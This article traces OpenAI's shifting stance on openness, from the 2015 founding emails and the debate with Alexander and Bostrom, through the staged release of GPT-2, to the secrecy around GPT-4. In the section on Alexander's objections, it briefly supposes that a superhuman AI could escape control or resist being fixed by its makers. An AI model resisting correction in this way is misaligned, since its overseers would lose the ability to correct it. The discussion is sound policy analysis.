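# OpenAI and openness: the 2015 founding rationale and its reversal

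## What did OpenAI promise in 2015, and why was openness thought safer?

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit artificial intelligence research laboratory. Its founders argued that powerful AI would be safer if many people had it than if one company did. Over the next decade OpenAI moved away from that position and then partly returned to it. In 2019 it held back a language model called GPT-2, in 2023 it disclosed almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4, and in 2025 it again released models that anyone could download.

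OpenAI's co-chairs were Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, a leading deep learning researcher, left Google to direct the research, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. Musk and Altman worried about Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles this exchange with other messages released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind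 was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk was a rival, so his opinion is weak evidence of what DeepMind intended.

Competition also shaped the launch. Brockman's early draft of the announcement listed $100 million in funding. Musk wanted a much bigger number so the group would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and he offered to cover whatever other donors did not. The founders announced $1 billion in commitments but said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

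### What the founders offered to share

"Open" has several meanings in AI, and the people in this story often blur them. Open publication means publishing research findings and methods. Open source, strictly, means releasing everything others need to study, rebuild and change a system. Open weights is narrower. It means letting anyone download a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, though the training data and training code may stay private. Someone who downloads the weights has the finished system and can run and alter it without the developer, and doesn't have to find the computers, data and skill needed to reproduce it from a paper.

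The launch announcement of 11 December 2015 was mainly about open publication and, to a lesser extent, open-source code. In *Introducing OpenAI*, Brockman and Sutskever (2015) wrote that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. They did not require researchers to publish, and they did not mention model weights.

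OpenAI wrote in its 2015 announcement that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* both quoted that wording, but in the copy that OpenAI (2015) now keeps on its site, the phrase ends at "as possible". The word "safely" was also a late addition. Musk and Altman traded drafts of the opening paragraphs on 8 December, three days before the announcement. Both drafts included the aim of disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible, with no reference to safety.

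OpenAI's legal papers make an even weaker commitment to openness. The certificate of incorporation was filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and later attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry. It states that the corporation's purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "Seek to" makes this a promise of effort, and the certificate doesn't explain when open-sourcing would be applicable. The next sentence, which rules out private gain for any person, has no such qualifiers.

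OpenAI made a firmer commitment to the US tax authority in 2016. It said that sharing research regularly with the public was "central to the mission" and that it would release its software under open source licences, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also said it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. These statements are compatible, since the owner of a program can license it to everyone, but ownership left OpenAI free not to do so with later software.

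In a post on its technical goals, OpenAI (2016) also said that it wanted to share its "plans and capabilities along the way". This is a separate kind of openness, because a laboratory can tell the public what it is planning and what its systems can do without releasing any code. OpenAI repeated the aim in its California registration, and Fortune (2026) found similar language about open sharing in the mission statement of the 2016 and 2017 tax filings.

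### The argument for many AIs

Musk and Altman went further in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy at the time of the launch. The blogger Scott Alexander (2015) reproduced the central exchanges in *Should AI Be Open?* six days after the announcement. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it would, but that it would be open source and usable by everyone instead of by Google alone. He said, without attaching any safety condition, that anything the group developed would be available to all and that people who adapted it would not have to share their changes.

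Put together with Altman's email of May 2015, the interview yields an argument in four steps:

1. People will build advanced AI whatever any single group decides.
2. The worst case is one AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or if a malicious person controlled it.
3. Many AIs of roughly equal power would keep any one bad actor in check.
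4. Developers should therefore spread AI as widely as they can, so that it extends the wills of many individuals.

The first step comes from the email. Musk presented the second and third to Levy as a choice between two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and said that "probably many is good". Levy then asked whether the founders would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil and used OpenAI's technology. Musk called it an excellent question that they had debated quite a bit. Altman thought that a great many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, just as most humans are good and together contain the bad ones. He feared Dr. Evil getting hold of the one supreme AI with nothing to counter it.

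The argument depends almost entirely on the third step, and Altman's analogy holds only under three conditions. First, defence has to be about as easy as attack, since a well-meaning majority is little help against a weapon that one person can make and nobody can stop. Second, the AIs have to be close to one another in power when an attack happens. Third, they have to do what their owners want, because otherwise it doesn't matter whether the owners are good.

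### Alexander's and Bostrom's objections

Alexander challenged the last two conditions. He opened with a parable in which the elites of the 1920s, afraid that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb, invent a bomb that anybody can build from car parts, although any mistake in assembly destroys a hemisphere. They send the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but assembly mistakes kill everyone within a week.

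For AI, he replaced Dr. Evil with a race between two developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control, and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral simply wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral would win any fair race. The hope had always been that the best researchers would side with Dr. Good and give her a lead. On this account, openness removes that lead and lets the most careless person in the world set the pace, because Dr. Amoral can download the principles Dr. Good has published and switch the machine on while she is still testing.

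He granted that the founders' plan makes sense if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, because there will then be many comparable systems and the main worry will be who owns them. He doubted both conditions. He thought there might instead be a hard takeoff, a very fast jump from modest AI to AI far beyond human ability. In his example, a program about as clever as a cow on 1 January is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He based his argument on evolution. Getting from cows to spear-carrying hominids took some twenty million years, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands, so perhaps most of the difference that matters lies in a narrow range of intelligence that a computer could cross by adding hardware. This is an analogy from biology, and in 2015 no measurement of AI progress supported it. If it holds, there is no long period in which everybody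 has an AI and the AIs balance one another.

The other doubt was whether people could control a superhuman AI. Altman, Musk and Levy all talked about who would *use* one, and Alexander thought this took the hard part, control, for granted. Programs do what their programmers wrote, which is often not what they meant. Google can fix its maps when they send a driver towards a cliff, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist being fixed. Tests on a weak system are also poor evidence about a strong one, which has many more options. Careful developers therefore need time, which they lose when research is published.

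He also thought the founders had overrated the danger of monopoly. People once feared that Microsoft would dominate computing, and then Apple and Google overtook it. Governments break up companies that grow too strong. An AI's owner could overpower the United States only if the AI outgrew the military before anyone in government could react, which would be a hard takeoff. If such an AI nonetheless stayed obedient, Dr. Evil would be a real threat, and the research should be kept from him. This argument relies heavily on governments and markets working as they had with Microsoft. A company could gain a great deal of power over several years without doing anything sudden enough to provoke a response.

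Both sides expected AI to surpass people and saw a race already under way. They disagreed about how fast the final progress to superhuman AI would be, whether its owner could reliably control it, and whether a monopoly or an accident was the worse risk. In 2015 nobody had evidence that could settle the first two questions.

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* influenced much of Alexander's essay, published the first long academic treatment of the question in 2017. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* uses "openness" mainly to mean the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, and it separates near-term effects from long-term ones. Bostrom mostly favoured openness in the near term. Free code lets more people use existing techniques at little cost, and he judged that faster progress would probably do more good than harm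 for some time.

In his long-term analysis, Bostrom distinguishes two problems. The control problem is how to build AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who hold such AI to use it for the common good. Openness helps with part of the political problem. If everyone has the same algorithms, one developer is less likely to capture all the benefits, and Bostrom quoted Musk's remarks to Levy on this point. But sharing algorithms also makes the race closer. Suppose that making a finished AI safe takes six more months of work, or that the safe version runs a hundred times slower. A developer with a long lead can accept either and stay ahead, but one with rivals close behind may have to give up its lead to do so. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. This is the same race Alexander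 described, except that it doesn't require a hard takeoff, only that developers be close together at the end.

Bostrom was also unconvinced that many AIs would restrain one another. Having many AIs does not keep any of them under human control, and he noted that competition among modern humans did little to help other hominid species. If laboratories copy the same open code, their AIs may all have the same flaw and fail together. Attack may also prove cheaper than defence in some future technology, for example if a destructive microbe were easy to engineer but ruinously expensive to protect against. Every additional independent actor would then add to the danger. Free code also does not make people equal, because computing power still costs money, so influence would tend to follow existing wealth.

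He did see safety benefits in letting outsiders examine a project, since developers deceive themselves more easily about their system's safety than about its performance. He thought sharing safety techniques was almost entirely good. For science and code, he suggested that timing might matter most. Whatever a laboratory published in the 2010s would probably have spread anyway before AI reached a dangerous stage, so a project could start open, collect the early benefits, and close later. But a laboratory that keeps the option of closing has not credibly committed to sharing advanced AI, and preventing a monopoly on advanced AI was the main reason for being open.

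### What the founders wrote to each other

OpenAI's founders had kept the option not to open-source some work from the start. On 24 June 2015, almost six months before the launch, Altman sent Musk a plan under which a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant in unclear cases. Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. There would be "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied that he agreed on everything. In December, Altman told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, which was more than he had planned in June.

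A second email, which OpenAI (2024) later published, is more specific. On 20 November 2015, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk's reply discussed the corporate structure but did not mention the rule. The bylaws that took effect on 4 January 2016 contain no such clause. They do give the board authority over all the corporation's activities, so the directors could still have blocked a release.

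The emails also show that the founders valued openness as a way to hire. Brockman wanted the announcement to appeal mainly to potential recruits. Musk wanted it to win over the general public too, but on 8 December he wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". OpenAI could not match its rivals on pay. It first offered founding staff $175,000 a year and added $100,000 the day after the launch, when it expected DeepMind to make counteroffers, while one recruit had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. OpenAI could also offer freedom to publish. Bostrom described how able young researchers build their reputations through published work and prefer employers who allow it, which gives a laboratory a self-interested reason to be open.

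On the morning of 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded his colleagues an email from a critic, starting an exchange that lasted less than an hour. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies the critic as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis had seen the OpenAI founders praising open-source AI in interviews. He warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world, linked to Alexander's essay, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. He was not neutral, since DeepMind and OpenAI were competing for the same people, but the argument was Alexander's and did not depend on who sent it.

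Sutskever answered 48 minutes after Musk forwarded the message and did not dispute the essay. He fairly summarised its argument that if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should "start being less open" as powerful AI got closer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk's entire reply, five minutes later, was "Yup".

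Although one quick email is not a policy, Sutskever gave safety as his reason for closing later and hiring as his only reason for sharing now. His plan also undoes Altman's argument to Levy that many AIs could check Dr. Evil. That argument works only if many people have AI when it becomes powerful, which is when Sutskever proposed to stop sharing the science. His plan left only a promise to distribute the *benefits* of AI, which a single laboratory could fulfill without sharing the technology.

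Within three months the founders were ready to tell outsiders some of this. A fact checker working on an article for *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research, and on 21 March 2016 Brockman sent Musk a proposed answer. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. The world would get the benefits of all the research in any case. In reply to a second question, he repeated that many agents of similar ability could restrain a bad one, and said he would not claim to have all the answers. Musk thought it sounded good. The draft gave safety as a reason for future secrecy but did not mention recruitment as a reason for present openness.

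On a mission page from around 2017, OpenAI turned the reservation into something like a rule. It promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but expected in the long term to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". In its 2018 Charter, it wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. OpenAI thus accepted safety, but not commercial advantage, as a reason for secrecy. It did not describe the processes, though, or give outsiders a way to check whether it was withholding something for safety or for commercial advantage.

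## What happened when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019?

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI forecast that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research, and that sharing work on safety, policy and standards would matter more as it did so. At the time, it was still publishing most of its research. Ten months later, it cited the forecast when it announced a language model called GPT-2.

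GPT-2 is a language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, collected by following links that Reddit users had shared and others had voted up. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page, although it sometimes changed the subject abruptly or described fires burning under water. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable.

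On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* and released a technical paper, code for generating text, and the weights of the smallest version. It withheld the larger weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

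Staff later explained more of their reasoning to Toby Shevlane for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered people telling him not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year he used it to generate fake news about Theresa May, and the quality startled him and the colleagues he sent it to. The worry about misuse was real, but Cameron also called the decision to hold the model back "a symbolic thing", a way to start changing publication habits years before it became urgent. He also wanted OpenAI to set the terms of the discussion before Google, which he expected to play down the risks. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar system.

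OpenAI had been fairly open about the symbolism, telling the public it wanted to provide a case study, but it did not mention Google. These interviews contain no evidence that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to earn money from it, but the wish to get ahead of Google did affect the timing.

### Nine months of staged release

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, a plan to publish the versions from smallest to largest and study the effects of each before deciding on the next. It later corrected its parameter counts for the three smaller models, so accounts give different sizes for them.

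| 2019 | Parameters | Count in early posts | Released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | Report on the experiment, template legal agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | Stronger detector, updated report |

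Meanwhile OpenAI shared the larger versions with selected outsiders. Cornell University studied how easily the model's text fooled people, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied its use for extremist propaganda. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarised the agreement with partners. They could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research and could not pass it on. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and show it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds, but this still gave it a veto over outside studies of its own model. Each agreement also took much negotiation, so most researchers who wanted to examine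 the full model could not.

OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people who understood little about machine learning, but nobody writing code for an attack. Solaiman and colleagues thought the press coverage had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that this monitoring could reveal amateurs and moderately skilled programmers but would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

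To test credibility, the Cornell researchers had each of the three larger models write 300 stories from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. Software removed stray material such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the top two was not statistically significant. Some readers suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story.

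OpenAI cited the small final increase in credibility, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to release the full model. The reasoning is sound on its own terms, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public and the full one added little. But a developer who always compares the next model with the last one released can take a long series of small steps without asking whether the total is acceptable. The larger jump in credibility had come with the August release. In an earlier Cornell survey, 72% of one group had judged GPT-2 articles credible, after a person had picked out the better samples, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious, and announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version in the same post.

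Researchers at Middlebury retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings and found that it could produce propaganda consistent with each ideology. Retraining also made the output harder for an existing detector to recognise. The detector almost never labelled human writing as machine-generated, though, so even a few flagged texts from one account would be grounds for suspicion.

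OpenAI's detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, in tests where half the samples were human and half were synthetic. Real platforms have a very different mixture. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are synthetic, and the detector catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of human posts. It will flag 95 synthetic posts and 495 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts are synthetic. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 99.9% on both kinds of text, about nine in ten flagged posts in this example would be synthetic. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgment and with information about accounts, such as how fast they post.

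The founders' 2015 argument depended on defence being about as easy as attack. OpenAI's results suggest that attackers had the advantage with synthetic text in 2019, at least when defenders had only the text to examine.

### Critics and defenders

Many machine learning researchers disliked the decision, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed it, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, wrote on his blog that GPT-2 was the kind of good work that any of tens of equally strong laboratories could be expected to produce within a month or two. TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019) repeated his phrase for it, "science-as-usual". Lipton took fake text seriously and had trained networks to fabricate product reviews in 2015, but he was puzzled about how one laboratory could achieve anything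 by withholding its copy of a technology that the whole field was developing.

He suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, so a wave of stories about a dangerous AI appeared on the day of the announcement. But embargoes are routine, and a laboratory can seek attention for a danger it believes in. Shevlane points out that any cautious developer who says a model is new enough to be dangerous is also claiming credit for a breakthrough. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) still described a field divided between those who saw the decision as a smart precaution and those who saw it as a stunt.

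How much GPT-2 improved on earlier models depended on the test. Researchers score language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On one set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 improved the record only from 18.3 to 17.5, and a critic joked on Twitter that an improvement of 0.8 had made it dangerous. On LAMBADA, which requires the model to use a whole passage to guess a word, the record fell from 99 to 8.6, while people score around 1 or 2. LAMBADA is the better guide to whether a model can keep a fake article coherent, so the critics were too quick to treat GPT-2 as a routine advance. They were right that most of the gain came from more data and computing power, which other laboratories could also buy.

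In a discussion reported by VentureBeat, Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, argued that withholding the model would hurt the students and academics with the fewest resources. She said it would hardly hinder malicious groups, who could rebuild the model from the published paper. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they were not highly confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones, and that they were considering giving vetted researchers access. The partnerships partly met Anandkumar's objection, but only for four institutions.

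Jeremy Howard (2019), a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of rebuilding GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. The original GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. A model ten times larger would need about 80, which anyone could rent for around $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 after trial and error. Howard concluded that OpenAI had given everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, much as security researchers warn a software maker before they publish a flaw. But he also noted that a government planning to disrupt an election could easily find $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

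Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made the fullest case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do, which isn't true of a bomb. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, but Photoshop did little harm to society because everybody had heard of it. Zhang accepted that a short delay might sometimes be wise, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date. He had also argued that the model's unselected samples were much worse than the showcased ones, but withdrew some of this claim after one of GPT-2's creators pointed out that he had looked at the wrong samples.

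In a reply published in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, the Stanford student Eric Zelikman doubted that text would follow the same course as photographs, because people mostly use writing to tell one another things and pictures to back it up. He worried less about long fake articles than about thousands of short, varied comments that simulate public support for a cause. Researchers had caught an earlier campaign against net neutrality rules in the United States because its fake comments used nearly identical wording. A language model could word each comment differently. Knowing that comments might be fake is a poor defence, since a forum is no longer useful to a reader who distrusts every stranger's comment. Zelikman conceded that somebody would probably put a copy of the model online within months, and that large companies and governments could train their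 own. He still thought withholding the model was worthwhile because it gave lawmakers some time and let researchers practise on a case with modest stakes.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and research groups, took up this idea of practice. It co-hosted a discussion of publication norms with OpenAI in March 2019 and began a joint project in June on staged release and internal review before publication. One of its employees told Shevlane that they did not yet "really have a good answer" for when a laboratory should stop publishing if each paper improves only slightly on the last.

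### The copies

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, set out to build his own 1.5 billion parameter model. Google lent him the computing power for free, and he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. He announced that he would publish the model on 1 July 2019, explained why at length, and invited anyone to change his mind. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his account of what followed. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not convince him, but he changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. He still stood by most of his arguments about GPT-2 itself, but he now thought that researchers would one day build something truly dangerous, and that they needed a habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then.

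Leahy's decision to withhold his model mattered less than it first seemed. In an *Addendum*, he reported that the model had a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, against 8.6 for GPT-2, and he judged it no more dangerous than the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released. Commenters on LessWrong called the gesture symbolic. However, Leahy thought that he knew how to fix the model and that another developer could save computing time by starting from it.

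Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their replication of GPT-2 in August, partly to show that it could be done. They titled their announcement "We replicated GPT-2 because you can too". AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that they used OpenAI's published information and open-source materials, and that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models, so the last stage of OpenAI's staged release protected very little. OpenAI said it kept to the schedule to give the community an example of a complete staged release.

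Some other groups followed OpenAI's lead. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own fake-news model, GROVER, in stages, and the company Hugging Face kept some models private. But holding back models fails as soon as one capable group declines to cooperate, and OpenAI could not make anyone wait.

### Was the danger real?

OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse, which could mean that its caution worked or that GPT-2 was never very useful to propagandists. Gokaslan and Cohen had made their copy public in August, and OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse in November. This suggests that the danger was small, although the copy had been available for only a few months.

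Anyone could download the full model from November 2019, so if the delay had been preventing serious abuse, that abuse should have followed. Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and one of the main defenders of the decision. In his newsletter in 2024, he wrote that every misuse on the original list had occurred, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and after simple interfaces had made them easy for unskilled people to use. His account is more credible because he was judging his own mistake. It favours the view that GPT-2 posed little danger, though it can't rule out covert use by a government.

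Clark also regretted that OpenAI had listed harms such as impersonation without running experiments on them. He suspected that withholding the model had provoked more replications than an ordinary release would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The title of the Brown announcement is consistent with that suspicion. Withholding a model of this kind could only have delayed its replication, because the cost of training kept falling. Clark put the cost at about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later, while *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the later figure at around $20.

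### GPT-3 and the move to an API

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3, publishing a detailed paper in May 2020 but not releasing the model's weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June, OpenAI began offering access through an API, which lets customers send text to its servers and receive the model's output. With an API, the developer keeps the weights and can monitor use, cut off customers and charge for the service.

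OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access through an API instead of releasing the weights. The income would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations apart from big companies could have used the weights. And OpenAI could respond to misuse through an API, whereas it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. This last reason addresses a real weakness of staged release, in which OpenAI could not undo any stage. But the API also protected OpenAI's income, and outsiders could no longer tell from the decision alone which motive had mattered more.

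In September 2020 Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Microsoft could build the underlying model into its own products, while other customers kept their access through the API. Keeping the weights within two companies limited how many people could misuse them, but exclusivity is a commercial term. By contrast, OpenAI had let its GPT-2 partners use that model only for non-commercial research.

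## Why did OpenAI stop sharing, and did it break a promise?

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights to itself but published a detailed paper about how it had built the model. It stopped publishing such details with GPT-4, which it announced on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is 98 pages long, but it deals mostly with test results and risks and covers the model's construction in a few lines. There, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 used the Transformer, the standard design for language models, and learned to predict text from public and licensed data, and that OpenAI then adjusted its behaviour using human feedback. OpenAI withheld nearly everything else, including the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used, how it had put the dataset together and the training method.

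OpenAI did describe a way to forecast a large model's performance from much smaller ones. It fitted a curve of the form L = aCᵇ + c, where L measures how badly a model predicts text, C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants. The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the curve still predicted GPT-4's result accurately. But the published chart shows computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so readers can see that the forecast worked but not how much computing power GPT-4 took.

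OpenAI gave two reasons for this secrecy: "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to show more details to third parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of transparency, but it didn't name the third parties or set a date.

The next day Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He said that GPT-4 had taken almost everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build, and that many companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to become the stronger reason later, when it would be easy to do a great deal of harm with such models. He also told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was primarily due to competition.

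Vincent then asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong," Sutskever replied. "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, was going to be unbelievably potent, open-sourcing it was a bad idea. He expected this to be "completely obvious to everyone" within a few years. Earlier in the same interview, however, he had attributed GPT-4's secrecy mainly to competition rather than safety.

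He said the same in a Stanford talk that April, when the lecturer Ravi Belani asked him whether safety or the need for money had driven OpenAI to close its models. He answered that the models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason, and that "right now, it is indeed the competitive phase" (Stanford eCorner, *Inside OpenAI*, 2023).

OpenAI's motives for openness in 2016 and secrecy in 2023 were both partly competitive. In 2016 Sutskever wanted to share research because it helped OpenAI hire. By 2023 OpenAI's greatest need was money for computing. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, but the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. So in 2019 OpenAI set up a company whose investors could earn a limited return. Investors have an interest in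 keeping valuable methods from rivals, and Microsoft wanted those methods for itself. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained to his deputies in 2022 that the partnership would lose $4 billion the next year, and called for a new agreement that would give Microsoft OpenAI's "know-how".

### Sutskever's case against open-sourcing

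Together, the two interviews contain a more careful argument than "we were wrong":

1. Open-sourcing AI stops power from concentrating in the few companies that build it, and is a good thing while models are weak.
2. Models will keep improving until one could, for example, set up and run a biological research laboratory by itself.
3. At some level of capability, it becomes irresponsible to give a model to everyone, because anyone who wanted to do great harm could do so easily.
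4. Developers should therefore stop open-sourcing models when they reach that level.

The argument depends on where the threshold lies. Sutskever said this was debatable and offered no test for it. But he put the models of 2023 below it, so by his own reasoning safety did not yet require OpenAI to close them.

The argument is also about releasing models, but in 2023 OpenAI began withholding information about how it had made one. Knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has doesn't enable anyone to run it. To justify this kind of secrecy, Sutskever would also have had to argue that publishing the methods behind a fairly harmless model helps others build a dangerous one sooner. This is plausible, and keeping methods from competitors could protect the lead that Alexander and Bostrom thought a careful developer needs, though a lead only helps if the developer uses it to work on safety. Sutskever did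 not make this argument in either interview, and he described competitive secrecy as "a maturation of the field".

Sutskever also left the founders' original worry unanswered. If AI becomes powerful enough for its misuse to be catastrophic, control of it by a few companies also becomes more dangerous. In 2015 Sam Altman wanted to protect against a single dominant AI by giving the technology to everyone. Sutskever granted at Stanford that openness did protect against concentrated power, but he rejected it for the most capable models without proposing another protection. He did describe the limit on investors' returns, which made OpenAI's obligation to them finite, like a bond, but that limit didn't restrict what OpenAI's leaders could do with the technology. OpenAI removed the limit in 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation.

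His forecast has not come true. OpenAI released open-weight models again in August 2025, so even the company he helped found did not think it obvious that open-sourcing AI is unwise. His narrower claim, that some future model will be too dangerous to release, could still be right.

It is unclear what Sutskever thought OpenAI had been wrong about. He had already proposed becoming less open, on safety grounds, in his January 2016 email to Musk, long before GPT-4. He may have meant that OpenAI should have become less open sooner. More likely, he used "we" to mean the organisation, and the error was its public position, especially Altman's promise at the launch to share everything. If so, Sutskever was publicly retracting a policy that he had privately expected to be temporary.

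### What outsiders lost

Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at the data company Nomic AI, objected most to the secrecy about training data. He told The Verge that people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge where it will fail, and that he would not trust a self-driving car trained without any experience of snow. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, accepted that a company has every right to keep such secrets. But he called the secrecy a "bad precedent" and asked how ethical researchers were supposed to propose fixes when GPT-4 gave false information.

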